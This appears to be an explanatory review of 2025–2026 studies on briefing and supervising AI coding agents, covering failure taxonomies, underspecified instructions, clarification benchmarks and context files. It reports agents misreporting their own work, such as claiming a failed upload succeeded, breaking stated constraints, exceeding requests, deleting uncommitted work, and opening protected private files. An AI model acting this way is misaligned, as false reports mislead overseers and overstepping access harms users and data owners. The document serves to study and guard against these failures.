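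The researchers compiled these numbers from free-text answers, so they reflect which tasks respondents thought to mention, not how all 99 would have answered if asked about each task. The respondents were recruited through AI-related projects on GitHub. People who follow such projects probably like AI more than most developers do, so their reservations are worth taking seriously.

The 13 observed developers supervised agents closely. All 11 who were building something new controlled the design, by writing the plan or revising the agent's draft. Two of the plans had more than 70 steps, but the developers never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across the group was 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer wanted users to score annotations by pressing a number key. In his prompt, he described how the feature should look and behave, listed the steps for building it, and told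 the agent to do only the first.

Among the 13 developers, those who knew the field well read the code more closely. The nine who worked in familiar areas and had agents write code reviewed every change. Three others, all working in unfamiliar areas, let the agent lead the implementation and mostly judged its work by its decisions and by how the program behaved. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations. Dhanorkar and colleagues found something similar, so French-Owen's habit of giving the agent more freedom where he knows less seems fairly common.

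### What has changed since

Most of the observed developers used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which are now several generations old, so the list of unsuitable tasks is best read as a record of 2025. Huang and colleagues expected better tools to change which tasks were suitable and to reduce the need for line-by-line review.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

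Baumann and colleagues call these sessions vibe coding based on who wrote the code, regardless of whether anyone read it. The label therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that professionals don't vibe. Five of the developers that Huang and colleagues watched reviewed every change and had the agent make the corrections, so their sessions could easily fall into the same category. Many users in *SWE-chat* were also clearly still checking something, since users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, whether or not the agent was writing all the code.

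Developers seem to find it harder to keep reading every change. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agents, and 56% said they inspected diffs. The studies drew on different groups and asked different questions, so their results don't show how much the practice has declined since 2025.

### Where developers and agents fall out

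Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 projects. Some of the sessions came from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies overlap. The researchers used a language model to search each session for episodes in which a developer's message showed that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or wanted. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

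The model then sorted the episodes into seven kinds. One episode could belong to several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | Built infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
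| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Announced that an upload had succeeded when it had not |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Made a change that caused tests to fail |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed a cache for a build failure in one particular file |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | Edited code when the developer had asked for an explanation |
| Botched a command | 2.87% | Used an incorrect file path |

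Faulty code was only the fourth most common reason developers objected to an agent's work. They objected about twice as often when an agent broke a constraint they had stated. Tang and colleagues attributed 73.68% of those cases to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. A hook or a permission rule might have helped more there than extra detail in the brief. A better brief looks more promising where the agent misread the developer's intent, since the developer had left out something important in 44.10% of those episodes.

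The study counted a problem only if the developer objected, so the developer noticed the problem in practically every episode. The method also affects the figures on how problems were resolved. Only 9.33% of episodes have a resolution in the logs. Of those, 91.49% were resolved after the developer pushed back, and 2.99% were resolved by the agent correcting itself. The count leaves out mistakes the agent caught before anyone complained, bugs nobody spotted, and bugs the developer fixed in the editor without comment. Minor bugs are especially easy to fix that way, so faulty code may be more common than the table suggests.

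The model classified 90.50% of episodes as ones where the developer lost only effort and trust, but this figure is rough because the model agreed with the experts on severity only 64% of the time. Another 8.44% of episodes caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to undo, including one in which the agent rewrote a project's saved history and deleted uncommitted work. Researchers studying 19 people would probably never see such a case. Anthropic has analysed an even larger set of logs, from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

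Even large studies can differ in what they count. In sessions run from a terminal, Tang and colleagues found about five episodes per 100 developer messages, far below the 46% rate of objections in *SWE-chat*. Part of the gap probably arises because Tang's team counted several complaints about one problem as a single episode, and because their second pass removed many candidates.

The problems also varied with the setting. Faulty code made up 22.89% of episodes in code editors but 8.49% in terminals, where broken constraints accounted for almost half. Damage in terminal sessions more often went beyond the code, for instance to a live website. Developers tend to delegate broader tasks from a terminal, but they also use different agents there, so the setting may not be the cause.

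Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, while faulty code made up a shrinking share. Agents didn't necessarily misreport their work more often, since the overall rate of episodes fell. But the shift suggests that developers should not relax their checks on an agent's account of its work as quickly as its code improves.

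## What happens when instructions leave things out?

A program has to do something in every situation it meets, even one nobody thought about beforehand. When a brief omits a decision, the agent makes it while writing the code, and the result looks no different from the parts the developer specified. Human programmers fill gaps too, but people used to be able to notice and settle ambiguities at several stages between a request and the finished code, as Onagh and Nayebi (2026) point out in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*. A language model goes straight from the request to the finished code.

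Agents can stop to ask for clarification, but they rarely did in the session logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, although a few worked alone for almost an hour at a time. Users stepped in more often, interrupting the agent in 4.5% of turns.

### One description, many programs

In an experiment by Onagh and Nayebi, each participant built one of two small Python programs. One was a function that suggests meeting times. It takes a list of the day's calendar events and the length of the new meeting, and returns the possible start times, or an empty list if nothing fits. The times should respect "typical working hours" and not conflict with existing events.

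The description seems complete, and most people could do the job by hand. Suppose the only event runs from 10:00 to 11:00 and the new meeting takes an hour. Whoever writes the function still has to settle at least these questions:

- **What are typical working hours?** If they are 9:00 to 17:00, nobody gets an 8:00 meeting. If they are 8:00 to 18:00, somebody might.
- **Must the meeting also end within them?** If only the start counts, the function can offer 16:30 for a meeting that ends at 17:30.
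- **How far apart are the possible starts?** With a 9:00 to 17:00 day, hourly starts give seven options and half-hourly starts give twelve.
- **Can a meeting start the moment another one ends?** If not, 9:00 and 11:00 both disappear, and the twelve options become ten.
- **In what order do the times come back?** A program that books the first time on the list will pick the earliest slot or the latest one accordingly.
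- **What if the events overlap or arrive out of order?** A function that checks only the gaps between neighbouring entries may offer a time in the middle of an event.
- **What if the requested length is zero?** The function could return every slot, return none or stop with an error.

Most of these versions would run without errors, and the description rules out few of them. How back-to-back meetings are handled depends on whether one comparison uses `>=` or `>`, a difference a reviewer could easily miss. The right choice depends on the people who will use the calendar, and the agent knows nothing about them.

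The function in the description also receives only times of day, with no date. In the second half of the experiment, participants learned that Friday meetings must not start after 15:00. The function can't tell from the time alone whether it is Friday, so this one-line rule may require a change to its inputs.

### Does it help to write the rules down first?

Onagh and Nayebi divided 72 people into three groups of 24. Everyone got the same task description and used the free version of ChatGPT, with GPT-4o, to write the code. One group started straight away, while another first filled in a basic template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.

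The last group had a more detailed template. It also asked for invariants, which are properties that must always hold, such as no suggested meeting overlapping an event. Other headings covered edge cases, things the program must never do, and rules for choosing among several valid answers.

The participants wrote at least five tests of their own and confirmed that their code passed them. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program and sorted the failures by type.

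| | No template | Basic template | Detailed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests failed, out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Failure rate on invariants | 92.71% | 85.42% | 31.46% |
| Failure rate on constraints | 76.49% | 71.06% | 51.36% |
| Failure rate on unsupported assumptions | 58.33% | 49.54% | 23.61% |
| Failure rate on edge cases | 48.15% | 47.92% | 31.02% |
| Failure rate on tie-breaking | 8.33% | 0% | 0% |

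The basic template reduced failures by only 8.7%, while the detailed one reduced them by 47.2%. Even so, only one of the 72 programs passed every hidden test, though all of them had passed their authors' own tests. Such tests prove little when the same person has overlooked a case in both the brief and the tests.

Nobody told the third group what the missing rules were. The template only prompted them to look for gaps and make decisions, and their decisions matched the hidden tests more often. Some of those tests were based on rules the researchers considered plausible for the domain, so a participant could fail one by making a different but sensible choice. A developer briefing an agent on a real project has an advantage because they can find out what the users want.

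The effect may be smaller than 47%. The simple comparison between groups was highly significant, but the estimated range for the reduction was 7% to 76% in a more cautious statistical model, and the reduction was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The groups also differed in more than prompt wording, since people who fill in a long template spend time thinking about the problem, so Onagh and Nayebi describe the result as an effect of specification work as a whole. Differences in how much people prompted the AI model did not explain the result.

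Participants also left some of their written rules out of their prompts. Those with the detailed template included about 60% of what they had specified, against 45% with the basic one. Participants who included more had fewer failures, 14.06 against 19.46, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

It would be useful to know which headings helped, especially since too much detail can also do harm. Onagh and Nayebi report that functional requirements, invariants and prohibitions were associated with better results, and acceptance criteria with worse ones. But the detailed template, as printed in the paper, has headings for the first three and none for acceptance criteria, while the basic template has a heading for acceptance criteria and none for the other three. The odds of passing a test were 2.8 times as high with the detailed template as with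 the basic one, the same ratio they report for functional requirements. Their analysis probably reflects little more than which template each person had, so it is weak evidence for or against any single heading.

#### After the requirements changed

The detailed template was less clearly helpful after the new rule was added. Four of the 24 programs in that group then failed tests they had passed before, compared with two in each of the other groups. The researchers suggest that explicit rules need to be maintained, because an old rule left in the specification keeps influencing the code.

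They also describe the damage as shallower with the detailed template, but this is true only in comparison with the basic one. The averages they report work out to about one broken test per affected program with the detailed template, four or five with the basic one, and one with no template. Only eight programs broke in this way, too few to establish a pattern.

#### How well people judged their own code

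Before seeing any results, participants estimated what share of the hidden tests their code would pass. Those without a template expected to pass about 57% and passed about 35%, an overestimate of 23 percentage points. They were just as overconfident after the requirement changed. Those with the detailed template underestimated their results, expecting to pass about 43% and passing about 66%.

Onagh and Nayebi call this better calibration, but an underestimate of 22 points is about as far off as an overestimate of 23. On the initial task, the basic group came closest, overestimating by about 6 points. Still, underestimating is the safer error when deciding whether to merge code, because it leads to another check. Listing 15 ways a program could go wrong also gives a person reason to doubt it.

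#### How far the result carries

The tasks were small enough to finish in an hour. The participants had all taken a course in requirements engineering (working out what software should do), so they probably filled in the templates better than most developers would. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a chat window, not as an agent that could read a codebase and run its own tests. An agent working in an existing project might have found the company's working hours in a settings file, but if nobody had written them down, even a better model would have had to guess.

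### Missing goals, missing context and missing constraints

The effect of an omission depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each in four harnesses. It used 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. It ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Some tasks involved repairing software or configuring servers, but many were office work such as scheduling or compiling reports.

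The researchers checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it followed the rules in the complete instructions, including rules it had never seen. They also counted tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure and charge for a model's work.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept the rules | Did both | Tokens per run | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
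| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 | 4.9% |

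Agents mostly failed to finish when they had no clear goal. Some reasonably stopped to ask questions, but nobody answered, and those runs usually counted as unfinished. Unclear context, such as which of several data sources to use, lowered completion nearly as much. It also made the work most expensive, probably because agents read and compared the options.

When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but none of the finished runs followed the rules. One task was to find three times for a customer meeting. The complete version forbade the agent to open protected files, and the tool descriptions warned that doing so exposed private information. The version with missing constraints dropped both warnings and told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so a new employee would probably have opened the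 files too.

The 4.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents break unstated rules in ordinary work. It does show that an unstated rule gives no protection when the agent has access and some reason to look. A vague rule gave some protection, but agents complied in fewer than half of the runs.

This kind of failure is also the hardest to notice, because a broken constraint may leave no trace in the finished product. If the goal is missing, the developer soon sees that the work is unfinished or wrong. If context is missing, the work takes longer and costs more. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro compiled the same report from server logs 12 times, under either complete or ambiguous instructions. All 12 reports were identical to the last byte, so someone reviewing only the reports could not have known that the agent had broken the access rules in five of the runs.

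An agent adding the login limit could likewise test its work on a copy of the real customer database, which the team would never allow, and hand over the same diff as an agent that used invented accounts. The developer would have to read the log of the agent's actions to find out, and a developer who didn't think to write the rule down may not think to check it either. This is one reason to restrict what an agent can do on live systems instead of relying on the brief.

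Huang, Li and colleagues advise people with little time to state the constraints first, then the result they want, and then the context. They did not test this advice, but their results support it, because constraints are what agents are least likely to ask about. A model is also worth testing on incomplete briefs before relying on it, because the two GPT models had the highest success rates when the instructions were complete and the lowest when they were not.

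### What agents recover by asking

A developer who can't think of every requirement might hope the agent will ask about the rest. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking helps. Its 100 tasks were built from jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client as many questions as it liked. The client was another language model that knew the full requirements but answered only what the agent asked. The agent then had to build the software without further help.

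GPT-5.6 Luna, a small 2026 model, completed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% with questions, and 75% when given the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed a little over half of the gap caused by missing information. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% with questions. The low scores without questions also suggest that the problem in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment wasn't just the age of GPT-4o, since a newer model can't work out which cancelled orders a client wants to refund if the instructions leave that out.

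The agents in *SWE-Clar* were explicitly told to clarify the important details, but they stopped asking too early. When they began coding, they had full answers on only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. An agent could also state a requirement correctly and still write code that violated it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed data should cause an error, then wrote code that converted one kind of malformed data into a valid empty list before checking it.

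Agents do worse when a gap appears only partway through the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, each with three to five such gaps. One instruction was to handle part of a version number "appropriately", which could reasonably mean stripping it, standardising it or leaving it to other code. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks when given full information, but 1% to 9% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

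Part of this drop comes from the test's design, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. The share of gaps that agents asked about is more informative, and no model reached 40% on the software tasks. The GPT models tended to start coding without noticing that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about more of the gaps, but about three-quarters of its questions were unrelated to any gap. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, which helped it solve more tasks, so these figures may improve quickly.

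Asking questions helps agents least when the instructions leave out constraints, because an agent that can open a file and knows of no rule against it has little reason to ask. Huang, Li and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if someone had answered their questions, by substituting each agent's average result on the complete version of the task. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because agents had asked in so few of those runs.

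How often agents ask questions depends on the harness as well as the model. In *AM-Bench*, agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A developer whose agent never asks anything may therefore be able to change that without changing the model.

### When a question is worth the interruption

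An answer can arrive too late to be useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that takes 30 steps to build a table by calendar quarter before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters. To measure the effect of delay, they removed information from tasks and supplied it at set points during the work.

In one set of general tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts in 78% of cases, almost the same as those that knew it from the start. When they learned it 30% of the way through, the figure was 50%, and by 70%, learning the goal was no better than never learning it. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, could wait until about halfway. After that, supplying them could do more harm than good, perhaps because the agent had to reconcile them with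 work already done. Constraints could come later in coding tasks than in general ones and still helped near the end, but there were only 18 coding tasks across all types of information.

Li and colleagues also found that agents did worse when they could ask questions while coding instead of only beforehand. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the models confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers.

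However, an agent can also ask too early. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of database tasks without access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. This is compatible with the *SWE-Clar* results, because the agents there could read the supplied files before and between their questions. The best time to ask seems to be after the agent has read the relevant code and before it changes anything, with later questions kept for problems that emerge only during the work.

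The models that Gulati and colleagues tested didn't ask questions early on their own. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average starting halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now old, but a developer can avoid the problem with any model by telling it to read the code and send its questions before it starts editing.

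Asking questions also has drawbacks, and *LHAW* (2026) lists three: the developer has to switch attention, work stops until the answer comes, and too many questions erode trust in the agent. An agent should ask when the benefit of the answer is likely to outweigh these drawbacks. Long and colleagues' participants found that the delay can be long when a developer runs several agents at once.

More questions don't necessarily produce better code either. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real bug reports and feature requests, then had various models ask about it before an agent started work. Without questions, the agent solved 41.6% of the complete reports and 22.4% of the incomplete ones. It solved 35.6% of the incomplete reports when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, and 36.8% when a much smaller model, trained by the researchers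 for the purpose, asked an average of 3.0.

The smaller model asked more often about the error, which seemed to be the most valuable information, although that ranking was uncertain. Its training also rewarded questions that a user could answer. Someone reporting a bug can share an error message or name their version of Python, but probably doesn't know the order in which the program's internal components run. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained the model without that reward, the agent solved 24.4% of the reports, hardly more than it solved without asking questions.

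*CONTRA* (2026) proposes another filter: ask only when different answers would make the program behave differently. On a set of ambiguous programming problems, this method found more of the important questions than Claude Code did with the same underlying model. For the meeting function, the agent would ask whether one meeting may start the moment another ends, since the answer changes which times people see. It could decide how to store the events internally without asking, since that wouldn't change what the function does.

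## What happens when instructions say too much?

In Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026), the product manager Wendy Breiding writes that people add a rule after each mistake and a workaround after each change of tools, but leave the old lines in place when a better model comes out. These leftover lines matter most in a context file, because the harness loads it for every task. A rule about testing the web interface, for example, is also in the model's context while it works on the database.

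### How an extra instruction can hurt

Breiding argues that every line of instructions competes for the model's attention with the developer's request, the code and the output of the agent's tools. "Write clean, maintainable code" uses some of that attention but gives no useful guidance, since a current model would try to do that anyway.

An instruction can also become outdated. Suppose a team moves its code from Python's `print` command to a logging system but leaves the line "Use print() for progress messages" in CLAUDE.md. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Xu and Wu tested Claude Code and Codex on conflicts like this across 40 projects. The agents followed the outdated file in about 90% of their choices, according to a summary in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026). Claude Code typically used `print` even though it pointed out the conflict in its closing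 message. Xu and Wu argue that the agents favor the file because models learn in training to give instructions priority, and the harness presents the file as an instruction but the code only as output from a file-reading tool.

When Xu and Wu added one sentence saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, the agents followed the code nine times out of ten. If a team is halfway through changing a convention, the same sentence could lead agents to follow the old one, because most of the code still uses it even though the documentation describes the new one.

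An outdated path or command does less harm to the result. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports that the agent hits an error, recovers and still delivers a correct fix, so the developer may never notice the wasted work. In the paper's tests, correcting the instruction was slightly better than deleting it, because the agent then needed one tool call to verify the fix instead of two.

Instructions can also contradict each other. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. The conflict may be hard to spot if the rules are in different places. When Anthropic's staff read logs of their own work with Claude Code, they found single requests that included both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation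 models* (2026) attributes these conflicts to overlap between the user's request, the system prompt (Anthropic's standing instructions) and skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them). Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder to do so.

Finally, even an accurate detail can push the model towards a worse method. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) looked at programming problems that models solved only after the researchers removed part of the description. In some of them, the description had given an accurate limit on the input, which led the model to attempt a clever optimisation and get it wrong. Without the limit, it wrote a simpler, correct program, such as one that tried every possibility. The study was exploratory and used short puzzles rather than agent tasks.

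### Do context files improve the work?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested context files on 438 tasks from real Python projects. Of these, 300 came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark based on popular projects. The other 138 came from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had added context files. Four agents, each with its own model, attempted every task both without a context file and with a model-generated one. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files. An attempt counted as a success if it passed hidden tests.

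The generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and by 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Both kinds of file clearly raised costs, the generated ones by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, and the developers' by up to 19%. Agents also took more steps, about three extra per task with a developer's file.

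Agents with a context file cost more because they ran more tests and searched and read more files. They also followed the file's instructions about tools. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Overviews of the codebase were less useful. Agents took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file with an overview as without one, presumably because they can search the directories themselves.

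The experiment's hidden tests check whether code works, so an agent gets no credit for following the team's naming rules or keeping a function readable, which is part of why developers write context files. The researchers also gave every new task a detailed description, which left less for a context file to add. The models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, date from 2025.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with newer models. Claude Code used Sonnet 4.6 and Codex used GPT-5.5. The agents worked on 15 and 17 tasks respectively, from three Python projects, and attempted each one three times in each of three conditions. They had either no guidance, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a set of notes to consult when they wanted. Across 288 runs, the success rates were close:

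| Guidance | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes to consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri estimates that guidance changed success by less than 10 percentage points for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex, but these bounds are uncertain because the experiment had so few tasks. It would have detected a true 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and Khatri calculates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. A very large benefit looks unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

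Khatri also examined runs that had failed only a few hidden tests, and concluded that the agents lacked engineering skill, not knowledge of the project. In one task, the program had to refresh a login token proactively, but the agent's code retried after a failure. The brief could also have been unclear, and one more sentence might have fixed it. That sentence wouldn't belong in a context file, because it concerns only one task.

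One project-specific fact did seem to change how Claude Code worked. The AGENTS.md file for the opshin compiler includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with it in the prompt, and 1.67 times with notes to consult. Its attempts also took about 24% less time with guidance. This comes from at most five tasks and wasn't statistically significant, and Codex showed no similar time saving. Still, an agent would plausibly benefit from knowing that a command is slow before running it.

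Other researchers have found clearer benefits. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) found that guidance helped after repeated refinement, but not when it was generated in one pass. It also cites an earlier study in which AGENTS.md files cut running time by 28.6% and output tokens by 16.6% on small, focused pull requests. So a context file doesn't always increase running time or token use, and its quality probably matters a good deal.

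Instructions can also improve the code while making it pass fewer tests. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks done in stages, told agents to avoid a list of wordy and overcomplicated patterns. The resulting code was 27.5% to 35.6% less verbose, depending on the model, but the strictest measure of success fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Telling agents to write a plan before coding lowered it by 3.6 points. Each instruction raised costs, by about 12% on average. A team that has to maintain the code for years might still accept the style rules.

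### Do agents follow the rules in the file?

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared individual instructions with the code that agents later committed. They collected 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, from 268 public projects. One language model picked out instructions whose effects would be visible in the files, such as a naming rule, and another wrote a script to check each one. An instruction to run a linter, a program that checks code for style and common errors, didn't qualify because the files don't show whether the agent ran it. Of 14,902 candidate instructions, 2,053 had an accepted script and at least one relevant commit.

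On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied. They followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. The table gives the averages for categories with at least 15 instructions.

| Category | Instructions checked | Average adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 15 | 85.3% |
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% |
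| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Quality | 37 | 63.5% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Management | 24 | 44.6% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Most of these gaps are too uncertain to rely on. Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than instructions about testing, and this was the only difference between categories that survived every statistical check. Adherence was higher for Copilot (66.0%) than for Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%), but the projects using each agent had different mixes of rules.

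The scripts are the weakest part of the study. When one researcher inspected 94 of them, only 71.3% checked the instruction correctly. Some were too strict because they treated an example in the context file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. Many others reported success whenever they found no violation, even if they had found nothing to check. A faulty script tends to repeat its mistake on every commit, so script errors alone may have put some instructions into the "always" or "never" group. Half of the instructions also had three or fewer relevant commits, which makes a perfect or zero score more likely. The split remained when the researchers kept only instructions with at least five commits, but that wouldn't remove the effect of faulty scripts.

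This result seems to conflict with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents followed context files closely. But they mainly measured whether agents used the tools a file named, which is one of the easier instructions to follow. An agent can use the right package manager every time and still ignore the rule about commit messages. If agents do follow each rule either almost always or almost never, a developer who sees an agent obey three rules can infer little about whether it will obey a fourth.

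A context file also gives no sign when an agent ignores it, as *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out. Rearranging the file may not help much. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that McMillan tested differently structured files in 1,650 Claude Code sessions and detected no difference in compliance. The same paper describes ContextCov, a system that turns AGENTS.md rules into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with those checks, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. When a program can check a rule, adding that check is more useful than adding another instruction in capitals.

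### What AI companies advise for newer models

AI companies now tell developers to write shorter instructions. They base this advice on extensive experience with their own models, but have published few measurements to support it.

Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Thariq Shihipar explains in the company's account that many of the old rules, though sometimes wrong, were meant to prevent the worst mistakes of earlier models. One rule was to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. This didn't suit unusually complex code or users who wanted fuller documentation. The new instruction is to match the comment density, naming and idiom of the surrounding code.

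Anthropic gives no scores or details of the evaluations. If the result is right, these models didn't need most of the prompt, but that doesn't show the prompt was doing harm. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* goes further, warning that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse, but it gives no figures. A team using a smaller or older model has less reason to delete its rules.

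OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly recommends describing the desired result instead of every step. Older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed help staying on track. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI says, the same detail can add noise, narrow the model's search for a solution or produce mechanical answers. It also recommends reserving words like "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions.

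OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of internal coding-agent tests, while reducing tokens by 41% to 66% and cost by 33% to 67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and does not say how many tasks it ran. Its advice covers repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions together, so the leaner setups could differ in several ways. The figures therefore support shorter prompts in general more than they support leaving out any particular kind of instruction.

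The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports a tip from Shihipar and Cat Wu, who both work on Claude Code. They think it is better to tell Fable to use its own judgement about when to write automated tests than to tell it to write them only for larger features and not for small changes to text or design.

The companies still give instructions, however. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers developers a prompt with a rule to skip new tests unless the user requests them, the project requires them, or they would catch a specific regression that existing tests would miss. The prompt also includes instructions to reuse existing code and avoid unnecessary abstraction. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 has a ready-made paragraph against unrequested features and refactoring. These rules correct habits the companies have noticed in particular models, so developers should expect to revise the rules when the models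 change.

Breiding would include information in a context file only if the model needs it and can't reliably discover, infer or retrieve it. She would keep the commands that build and test the project, the choices a team has made between reasonable alternatives, constraints that would cause serious problems if broken, and facts that seem false to an outsider, such as that a folder named `legacy` is still in production. She would remove general advice, complete directory listings and formatting rules that a tool already enforces. Her article reports no measurements, but the experiments on context files fit her test fairly well. The codebase overviews, which an agent can reconstruct, didn't help, while the warning about slow tests may have helped.

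### What must hold, and how to work

Advice to delete instructions is compatible with the evidence that agents go wrong when instructions leave things out, because the two concern different instructions. In the experiment by Onagh and Nayebi, the template that cut failures prompted people to decide what must always be true and what the program must never do. In *AM-Bench*, agents broke constraints they had never seen. A more capable model can often find a better method than the developer's, but it can't work out a team's private decisions from code that doesn't contain them.

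Here is how the distinction might apply to the login limit:

| Instruction | What to do with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A locked account must stay locked for 15 minutes." | Put it in the brief | The team has to choose the length |
| "Never test on real customer data." | Put it in the context file and block access | It applies to every task, and a breach may leave no trace |
| "The full test suite takes 20 minutes, so run the login tests first." | Put it in the context file | The agent would otherwise learn this by waiting |
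| "The login code is in `login.py`." | Leave it out | The agent can find the file, and the line will be wrong if the file moves |
| "Read the code, list three designs, then pick one." | Leave it out | The agent can choose how to reach a design |
| "Write secure, high-quality code." | Leave it out | It doesn't settle any decision |

Some steps are really constraints. Breiding gives the example of code that a program generates from another file. A developer may need to tell the agent to change that code only by running the generator, because the next run would overwrite a manual edit. If any other method that passed the same checks would be acceptable, the developer can usually leave the method to the agent. Otherwise, the step belongs in the instructions, preferably with the reason. OpenAI similarly advises against step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters".

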